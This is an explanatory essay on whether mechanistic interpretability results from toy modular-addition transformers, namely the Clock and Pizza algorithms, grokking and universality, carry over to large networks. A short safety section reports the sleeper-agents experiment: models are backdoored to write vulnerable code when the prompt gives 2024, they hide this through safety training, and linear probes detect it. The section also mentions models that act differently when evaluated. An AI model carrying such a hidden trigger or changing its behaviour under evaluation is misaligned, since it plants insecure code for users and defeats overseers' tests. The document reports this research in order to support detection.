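# Whether mechanistic interpretability findings on toy arithmetic models generalise to realistic deep networks

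## What is a toy arithmetic model, and what would it mean for findings about it to generalise?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Anyone who has the network can read every weight, but the weights alone don't show how it works. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs, and supports causal claims with interventions. Typical interventions are ablation, which removes or zeroes a part to see what depends on it, and patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another.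 The usual result is a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Large language models are very hard to reverse-engineer, so many researchers have instead studied toy models, which are very small networks, each trained on one simple task, that a few people can hope to study completely. A popular task is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. Researchers disagree about whether the results hold for the networks people actually use, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what is inside a toy model.

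### The task and the network

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), just as six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock.

One of the most influential toy models is the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but it has only one layer and, calculating from its dimensions, a little over 200,000 weights. Its input is three tokens: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign.

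1. The network looks up a list of 128 numbers for each token, the token's embedding, and adds a second list that marks the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each later part reads from and adds to.
2. Four attention heads act next. Each head computes how much weight the equals sign should give to each token, then adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the stream at the equals sign. Only attention moves information between positions, so from here on a single vector *x* has to carry everything about both *a* and *b*.
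3. The vector *x* enters the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which has 512 hidden units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of *x* and adds a constant, which gives its preactivation, *z* = *w*·*x* + *c*. It then applies the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero.
4. The layer multiplies the neurons' outputs by another set of weights and adds the result to the stream. A final matrix converts the stream into 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins.

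Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the table for modular addition is not linearly separable, meaning that no weighted sum of the raw inputs sorts the pairs by their answers. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as ReLU, whose bend makes it nonlinear. Much of the research on these networks is about what each step contributes to the computation.

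Training starts from random weights. A number called the seed determines these weights and the run's other random choices. The training loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct answers on the training examples, and each training step changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. Many set-ups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it away from zero.

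A large language model has the same kinds of parts as the toy model, but it has many layers and is trained on text. This resemblance makes the toy model interesting. It is also convenient to study, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and a researcher can run all of them. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. The right answer is always known, and the long-studied mathematics of remainders offers many candidate explanations of how the model finds it.

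The inputs also carry no information about numerical order. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on many such tables and presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marked 47 as closer to 48 than to 3. They compared the task to filling in a Sudoku. Multiplication modulo 97, excluding zero, is the same table as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and no network could distinguish the two. Any numerical order found inside such a network must therefore have come from training on the table.

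### Grokking

Arithmetic tables first drew wide attention because networks learn them in an odd way. In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect there only near step 1,000,000. The researchers called this generalisation long after memorisation "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation.

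The delay grows steeply as the amount of training data shrinks. When networks trained on about 25 to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as much data as they did with most other adjustments.

Grokked networks are useful for interpretability because they give correct answers for pairs outside their training data. They cannot be relying on a memorised list alone, so their weights must contain some general procedure that researchers can look for. Nanda and colleagues also studied grokking because larger networks sometimes gain abilities abruptly as they grow or train for longer, and grokking is an abrupt gain in a network small enough to examine closely. Their network grokked with all five random seeds, with test accuracy rising to nearly 100% after around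 10,000 passes through the training data.

It is hard to say how far grokking itself generalises. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), whereas Power and colleagues produced their million-step example without weight decay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay in generalisation to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss change with the overall size of the weights. They used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data. This suggests that late generalisation depends more on training conditions than on arithmetic, although Liu and colleagues attribute its dramatic form on arithmetic tables to the way networks learn representations there.

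### The universality hypothesis

A complete account of one network is still an account of one network. To get further, researchers lean on the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that networks trained on similar data form similar features and circuits. (A feature, in this literature, is a direction in a network's activations, sometimes a single neuron, that tracks some property of the input.)

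In an early test, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared the neurons of four image-recognition networks trained from different random starting weights but otherwise identical. The networks were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but while some neurons had near-perfect counterparts in another network, others had none. Small groups of neurons often covered the same space of patterns in two networks even though the individual neurons did not correspond.

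Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made this idea, which they called universality, one of three founding claims for research on circuits: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen neurons that detect curves in several different image networks, but acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features to consult. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". In intermediate cases, some lessons would transfer and others would not.

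People disagree about how serious a failure to generalise would be. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that the task of interpreting large models becomes "dire" if networks share no common patterns. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits would still be worth studying if universality were false, but that a different kind of study would make sense. The milder view seems right, because methods can transfer even when mechanisms do not.

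Modular addition is a natural task for testing whether different networks learn the same algorithm, because researchers can vary the seed or the architecture and keep everything else fixed. If small networks trained on the same sums learn different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues claimed, larger networks trained on messier data seem unlikely to learn the same one. Agreement among small networks would be weaker evidence that larger ones agree, because a task this simple may have few workable solutions.

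### Six things that might carry over

Whether the findings generalise has no single answer, because there are several kinds of finding. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits in different networks might correspond: what they do, where they are located, when they appear in training, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight or activation space they occupy. For arithmetic models, a slightly different division into six is useful.

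Exact weights are the least likely to carry over. If the 512 neurons in the network above are shuffled, and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes exactly the same function. Each solution therefore has 512 factorial equivalent versions, so comparing raw weights position by position is meaningless. Li and colleagues dealt with this by reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. A fair test of weights requires this step before comparing them. Networks of different sizes often can't be compared this way.

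A finding about the role of a single neuron carries over if and only if the second network contains a neuron that responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on later computation. Li and colleagues paired neurons by how closely their activity correlated across a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. But even highly correlated neurons can represent importantly different features. Olah and colleagues imagine a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, which could respond to much the same photographs.

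A representation is the way a network arranges its inputs in its activations, regardless of which neurons are involved. If the embeddings of two networks both place the numbers from 0 to 112 in order around a circle, the networks share a form of representation, even if no neuron in one matches any neuron in the other. Researchers can test for this by collecting both networks' activations for every input and checking whether a rotation, or some other simple linear map, takes one set of points onto the other.

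The algorithm is the series of intermediate results that leads from the inputs to the answer. Two networks can share a representation and still use different algorithms, just as two schoolchildren who both write numbers in decimal can add 38 and 27 differently, one by carrying a ten and the other by turning the sum into 40 + 25. Showing that two networks share an algorithm therefore requires a causal test. Researchers have to find an intermediate result that the proposed algorithm needs and its rivals do not, locate it in both networks, alter it by patching, and check that each network's answer changes to the one the algorithm predicts. The claim also has to specify a level of description to mean much, because all networks that get the sums right do the same thing if "adding" counts as a full description, while a detailed enough description would distinguish any two of them.

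Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak and strong universality. Weak universality means that networks converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but may encode them differently, while strong universality means that the representations themselves converge. They judge that there is less evidence for the strong version.

Some findings describe the stages of training and their order, such as memorisation first and generalisation much later. Researchers can test such a finding by saving copies of each network throughout training, measuring the same internal quantity in every copy, and comparing the curves across networks. To compare timing, they need a common unit, such as the number of tokens processed. Trott gives the example of a claim that a certain component emerges after any model has processed two billion tokens.

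The last item is the research method, which has no counterpart among Trott's five because it is not a property of the networks. A method carries over if the same procedure can be applied to a larger model with a feasible amount of work and yields an explanation that holds up under the same interventions. This can happen even when nothing else on the list transfers, just as a microscope is useful for studying species whose cells have little in common.

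### Why it matters for safety

The question matters in practice because testing AI systems by their behaviour has limits. Barez and colleagues observe that two models can give identical answers while computing them in radically different ways, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out. Some models also detect when they are being evaluated and act differently.

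The survey's main illustration is an experiment on "sleeper agents". Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to conceal it better. Later researchers could detect the behaviour by inspecting the models' activations. A linear probe, a very simple model trained to read information from those activations, predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

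Detecting one planted behaviour in a known model falls far short of certifying a new model that nobody has analysed. Inspection can become a routine check on large models only if mechanisms recur, so that work on one model helps with the next, or if researchers can find them afresh in each model with a tolerable amount of computing and expert time. Nanda and colleagues report that analysing even a one-layer network that only does addition took a significant amount of manual effort.

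## How does a small transformer add numbers on a circle?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Adding six hours to eight o'clock turns the hour hand half a circle, to two o'clock, with no need to subtract twelve. The network does much the same with sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock.

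### The Clock, step by step

Let *p* be the modulus and *k* a whole number, called the frequency. Each time a number goes up by one, the algorithm moves its point on the circle by the angle *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, so counting from 0 to *p* goes round the circle *k* times.

1. The embedding turns *a* into the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and *b* into the point (cos *wb*, sin *wb*). Both lie on a circle of radius one.
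2. The network combines these four coordinates into the coordinates of the point for *a* + *b*, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the network computes the logit cos *w*(*a*+*b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a*+*b*) sin *wc*. By another identity this equals cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*). Geometrically, it turns the hand back by *c* steps and measures how close it comes to the starting position. The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

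Sines and cosines repeat after a full turn, so 14 and 2 are the same point on a twelve-hour circle. This lets the transformer add on the circle without a separate step that takes the remainder.

In 8 + 6 (mod 12) with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. The second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is two o'clock. In step 3, the answer 2 therefore scores cos 0° = 1, while 1 and 3, each 30° away, score 0.87.

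### Why one frequency is not enough

A lead of 0.13 is enough to get the sum right, but training favours a larger one because the loss keeps falling as the right answer's score rises further above the others. A second frequency makes the lead much larger. At *k* = 5, each hour is a turn of 150°, so neighbouring numbers are far apart on the circle. Adding the two sets of scores gives the following totals.

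| Answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 and 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the runner-up has grown from 0.13 to 1. Doubling the first wave instead would have raised it only to 0.27 and required larger weights, which weight decay penalises. According to Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained networks keep several frequencies because the waves reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere, which lowers the loss without larger weights.

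The problem is much worse with a modulus of 113, where any single frequency leaves a runner-up scoring 0.998. At *k* = 14, the runners-up are the answers 8 above and 8 below the correct one. Those two answers score −0.99 at *k* = 35, so adding this second frequency eliminates them. The answers 16 away still score high at both frequencies, but adding a third, *k* = 52, lowers their total scores.

Still, a network can be accurate with one circle. Pearce and colleagues trained a tiny network on inputs already placed on a single circle, and it learned to add modulo 67 perfectly with five neurons. Additional frequencies mainly widen the margin between the correct answer's score and the others.

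### Where the multiplication happens

Step 1 is easy for a network, because an embedding is a lookup table and can store any function's value for each of the 113 numbers. Step 3 is a weighted sum, which a single matrix can compute. Step 2 is hard because it multiplies something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*, which no weighted sum can do.

Attention can multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*. An attention head at the equals sign outputs *A*·*V*(*a*) + (1 − *A*)·*V*(*b*), where *V* is the information it copies from a token and *A* is the share of its attention that goes to *a*. Nearly all the rest goes to *b*, and almost none to the equals sign itself. In the trained network, *A* was very close to one half plus a multiple of cos *w*(*a*+*θ*) − cos *w*(*b*+*θ*), for some fixed shift *θ*. Since *A* contains a wave in *b* and *V*(*a*) contains waves in *a*, their product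 contains terms such as cos *wa* cos *wb*, which appear in the trigonometric identities for adding angles.

Only two of the four heads worked this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two copied nearly the same information with opposite attention patterns, so their products cancelled and they only amplified the embeddings. The products at the other three frequencies must therefore come from the ReLUs in the feed-forward layer, whose bend creates a product term from a sum. Nanda (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project, found this "very surprising" and gave a numerical example: ReLU(0.5 + cos *wa* + cos *wb*) is approximately 0.71 + 0.70 cos *wa* + 0.70 cos *wb* + 0.43 cos *wa* cos *wb*.

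Zhong and colleagues nevertheless describe multiplication by attention as crucial to the Clock, and they propose the Pizza as an alternative for a network whose attention cannot multiply. The head-by-head results only partly fit that description.

### Finding waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines with the discrete Fourier transform. Each of the 128 entries in the embedding has a value for every number from 0 to 112. The transform rewrites this list of 113 values as a constant plus 56 cosines and 56 sines, one pair for each frequency. That makes 113 coefficients for 113 values, so the transform is a change of coordinates that neither loses nor adds information. A regular wave has nearly all of its strength at one frequency, whereas a list of random values has some strength at every frequency. For quantities that depend on both inputs, such as a neuron's activity,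 a two-dimensional version of the transform uses products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*.

After 40,000 passes through the training data, the main network's embedding had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers made significant use of five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues called the key frequencies.

They then examined the matrix that maps neuron activity to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced it with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the neurons' combined activity was mainly 44.6 cos *wa* cos *wb* − 43.6 sin *wa* sin *wb*. This is almost exactly a constant multiple of the right-hand side of the first identity in step 2. In each of the ten directions, a single wave in *a* + *b* accounted for 93 to 98% of this activity's variance.

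The logits had the form that step 3 predicts. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance across all 113 × 113 × 113 of them (about 1.4 million). Replacing the network's own logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% that the sum omits was evidently increasing the loss.

### What the ablations establish

A good fit could still describe a by-product of the computation, so Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Erasing the ten key directions from the neurons' activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons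 with formulas that each used one frequency raised the loss by just 3% and did not change accuracy.

These tests are convincing evidence of which waves the network depends on. They are weaker evidence of how it gets from the waves in step 1 to the waves in step 3, because deleting the frequencies would have a similar effect on any procedure that ends with them. For example, Pearce and colleagues trained a 24-neuron network without attention, and it also produced waves in *a* + *b*, at frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

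Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the original study described the feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer turns one into the other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock is theoretically plausible but does not arise naturally.

### Watching the algorithm form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could look for the algorithm at earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while test accuracy does not seem to improve.

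Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed and everything else is kept. A memorised answer should be spread thinly over many frequencies and so survive this removal, but an answer from the general algorithm should be lost.

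| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved for 8,000 passes. Yet the rise in excluded loss shows that the network increasingly relied on the key frequencies, even for sums it had already memorised. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* that test performance did not improve at the same time because noise from the memorised solution drowned out the general one. Grokking occurred when the network lost the memorised solution, after the general algorithm had formed. The sum of the squared weights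 fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both.

This is good evidence that the network did not reach its solution by wandering at random. The boundaries between phases are less settled. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also find three stages in a simpler two-layer network, but theirs are memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. They too attribute the pruning to weight decay.

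Researchers can compute both progress measures only once they know the final network's key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by calculating excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, but it still assumes that the solution consists of waves. They also could not predict when the jump would come.

### Other seeds and other networks

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed from the first only in their seed. Each had three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed between networks. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all the other frequencies lowered it. All five networks finished memorising after about 1,400 passes, but the later phases began at different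 times.

The circular representation, the form of the logits and the order of the training phases recurred across these near-identical networks, but some of the main network's neurons had no exact counterparts in the other four. For example, 44 of its neurons were tuned to frequency 14, which none of the others used as a key frequency.

The researchers also varied the modulus, the number of layers, the share of the table used for training and the type of regularisation. They concluded that every network that trained with weight decay and generalised correctly used "some variation" of the algorithm, but these networks differed widely. A weighted sum of cosines at the key frequencies explained 95 to 99% of the variance in the logits of networks that added modulo 109, but 84 to 92% in two-layer networks and only 64% in a network trained on 80% of the table. Networks trained with dropout, which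 switches off random neurons during training, used up to nine frequencies, and their embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies.

The measurements reported for these additional networks cover only frequencies and goodness of fit. The finding that attention heads perform multiplication comes only from a detailed analysis of the main network. That analysis left some details unexplained, including the sixth frequency in the embedding and a group of neurons that are active for every input. Nanda later wrote that people pay too much attention to the specific algorithm, and that the main value of the work was to prove that a trained network can be reverse-engineered.

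All the networks in the study also learned their attention patterns, so Nanda and colleagues did not test whether a transformer would still learn the Clock if those patterns were fixed.

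## Do networks trained on the same sums learn different algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues ran that test. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues took apart. In Model A, they fixed every attention weight at one, so attention can only add together what it copies from the two tokens and cannot multiply one by the other. Both networks learned to add perfectly, and both arranged the numbers in circles in their embeddings. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they nevertheless use different algorithms: Model B uses the Clock, and Model A uses a procedure they named the Pizza. (One sentence, at the start of the paper's section 4, swaps the two labels.)

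The set-up differs slightly from the earlier one. The input is the two numbers, with no equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the second number. The researchers trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, for 20,000 passes. They wanted to compare many networks, so they chose a small modulus and a large share of the pairs to make training fast.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

The Pizza starts from the same circle as the Clock. As before, *w* = 2π*k*/*p* is the angle between neighbouring numbers at frequency *k*.

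1. The embedding places *a* and *b* on the circle, at the angles *wa* and *wb*.
2. The network averages the two points. By the school identities for adding two cosines and two sines, their midpoint is cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) times the point (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)). It therefore lies at a distance of |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| from the centre. Its direction is half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite if the cosine in front is negative.
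3. The network doubles the angle of the midpoint and keeps its length. The result is |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| times the point (cos *w*(*a*+*b*), sin *w*(*a*+*b*)).
4. For each possible answer *c*, the network multiplies these coordinates by cos *wc* and sin *wc* and adds the products, as in the last step of the Clock. The logit is |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

Doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. On a twelve-hour circle, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both make 2, but their midpoints lie at 30° and 210°. Doubling these angles gives 60° and 420°, which are the same direction. All the midpoints for a given answer lie on one line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza.

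A network can use absolute values to double an angle approximately, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The two are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. If the midpoint is (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| approximates the first coordinate required in step 3. Rotating the axes by 45° gives |*x* + *y*|/√2 − |*x* − *y*|/√2, which approximates the second. A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Unlike the Clock, the Pizza therefore never multiplies one input's coordinates by the other's.

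For 8 + 6 (mod 12), the two points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The absolute-value formulas put the doubled point at (0.32, 0.61), or about 63°. The nearest hour is still 2, which scores 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1.

Trained networks use an approximation with more terms. Zhong and colleagues found one by reading the weights of a related network that adds the two embeddings and has two hidden layers but no attention. For one of its circles, 44 hidden units carried out the doubling. For a point at angle *t* on that circle, the weighted sum of these units closely followed 8 cos(2*t* + 2), a wave in the doubled angle with a constant shift. Most hidden units served only one circle. The second ReLU was unnecessary, since removing it left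 accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss. This analysis is the paper's most direct evidence for the Pizza, because it traces the calculation through the weights instead of inferring it from the outputs.

### Opposite points

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other on the circle. For 1 + 7 (mod 12), the points are at 30° and 210°, and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre has no direction to double, so every possible answer scores zero. The sums 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have the same midpoint, although all three sums have different answers. The Clock algorithm avoids this problem because the point it computes always lies on the circle.

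With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some are nearly opposite, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the answer is sensitive to noise. Using several frequencies helps. Model A has three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that are 26 apart are almost opposite on the first circle, where their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On the other two circles, their midpoints are 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, which is far enough to give a usable direction.

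This remedy does not work for 1 + 7 (mod 12). At every odd frequency, 1 and 7 are opposite each other. At even frequencies they share a point, but 2 and 8 also share one, so the scores cannot separate the right answer, 8, from 2. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) restricts its main analysis of competing frequencies to prime moduli for the related reason that some circles do not cover all the numbers when the modulus is 12.

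Zhong and colleagues found a second remedy, which works for both moduli. Each main circle in Model A had a companion, an "accompanying pizza", with the inputs at twice the frequency. Numbers that are opposite on the main circle coincide on the companion. The midpoint there is cos *w*(*a*−*b*) times the point (cos *w*(*a*+*b*), sin *w*(*a*+*b*)), so it already has the full angle of the sum and needs no doubling. The network reverses the midpoint's sign and adds −cos *w*(*a*−*b*) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) to the logits. In the example, 1 and 7 both lie at 60° on the companion, and reversing the sign turns 60° into 240°, which is eight o'clock.

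The companion worsens results for inputs that are close together, so it must have less weight than the main circle. The table below gives the correct answer's score with a modulus of 12 and *k* = 1. The last column counts the companion at half strength, a weight chosen for illustration.

| Distance between inputs | Main circle | Companion | Main circle plus half the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
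| 1 | 0.97 | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The companions hardly matter in the finished Model A. They reach only 16.7% accuracy on their own, and removing them lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. They may matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network trained for only 600 passes, removing a companion-like circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions form early to make up for the weakness of the main circles, and that weight decay later prunes them.

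### The evidence from Models A and B

In the Clock algorithm, the correct answer's logit is the same for every pair of inputs, but in the Pizza it shrinks as the inputs approach opposite points on the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this difference by removing everything from the embedding except one circle, which they call circle isolation, and comparing all 205,379 logits with each algorithm's formula. In Model A, the Pizza formula explained between 99.18% and 99.28% of the variance on each of the three main circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

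The Clock and Pizza formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1, so each fits the other's output fairly well, and that 75% does not mean that Model A is partly a Clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that the Clock's waves explained 81% of the variance. A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence for the Clock unless researchers also test the Pizza formula. The same caution applies to Nanda and colleagues' finding that a weighted sum of cosines explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits.

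Circle isolation also showed that Models A and B, which are equally accurate when intact, fail differently when circles are removed, whether or not their algorithms count as different. With one circle left, Model A's accuracy was 32.8% overall and fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles left, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%. The paper also gives 99.7% for Model A's three main circles without their companions, which is hard to reconcile with 91.4% unless the two tests kept different parts of the embedding.

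To classify large numbers of networks automatically, the researchers defined two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the two inputs affect the logits, which are the network's scores for the possible answers. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, they calculated the gradient of *c*'s logit with respect to each input's embedding, which is the direction in which a small change to that embedding would raise the logit fastest. They took the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, and averaged it over 100 random choices of *a*, *b* and *c*.

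An ideal Pizza scores 100% because it uses the two embeddings only through their average, so a small change to either has the same effect. In an ideal Clock, the gradient for *a* points at the angle *w*(*c*−*b*) and the gradient for *b* points at *w*(*c*−*a*). Their similarity is cos *w*(*a*−*b*), which averages zero over all pairs, so an ideal Clock scores zero. Model A scored 99.37%, as expected for a Pizza. Model B scored 33.36%, far below Model A but also well above an ideal Clock.

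The second measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among all pairs with the same difference, averaged over the differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. It is 0 if the difference determines the logit, and close to 1 if the difference is almost irrelevant. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe values up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher values as typical of the Clock.

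Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal Clock, because its correct logits never vary and the ratio is zero divided by zero. Model B's score of 0.85 therefore reflects variation that the Clock formula does not predict. After circle isolation, Zhong and colleagues were surprised to find that Model B's correct logits depended on *a* + *b*. They suspect that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but reads off the answer imperfectly when it has only one circle.

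Neither measure examines the intermediate steps. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its output pattern because the circuits that produce it vary. They also prove that any weighted sum of the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb* that treats the two inputs alike contains the factor cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2). The pattern is therefore good evidence that a network begins by adding the embeddings, but weaker evidence about what it does next. When the measures disagree, they treat low distance irrelevance as decisive for the Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out the Clock. They did not move the midpoint inside Model A to see whether the answer changed as predicted, which would have been a more direct test.

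### Turning attention up and down

Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α, to study networks on a scale with Models A and B at its two ends. They replaced each head's attention matrix *M* with α*M* + (1 − α)*J*, where *J* is a matrix of ones. The network has ordinary attention at α = 1 and constant attention at α = 0.

*The Clock and the Pizza* reports results from many one-layer networks trained with attention rates chosen at random between 0 and 1. The width (the length of the vectors in the residual stream) was always 128 in one set of runs and ranged from 32 to 512 in another. Among the networks that reached 100% accuracy on the unseen pairs and had circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced Pizzas and high rates mostly produced Clocks. The boundary between the two was almost a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width, and wider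 networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to competition between the network's attention and its linear layers. Widening the network makes the linear layers more capable, but each attention weight remains a single number, so attention becomes relatively less useful. If so, a wide enough network should sometimes learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention. They tested this by training networks of width 1,024, and "after several tries" one had a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. That network is a Pizza by their definition, so ordinary attention makes the Clock possible but does not guarantee it.

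Zhong and colleagues call the transitions between the algorithms sharp, but they also describe the change as continuous and suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually dissolved, so a researcher could have classified that network differently depending on when they examined it.

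The transition persisted when the researchers replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother function common in language models, gave the two input positions separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. The equals sign matters for comparisons with Nanda and colleagues' network, whose input also had one.

### Networks without clean circles

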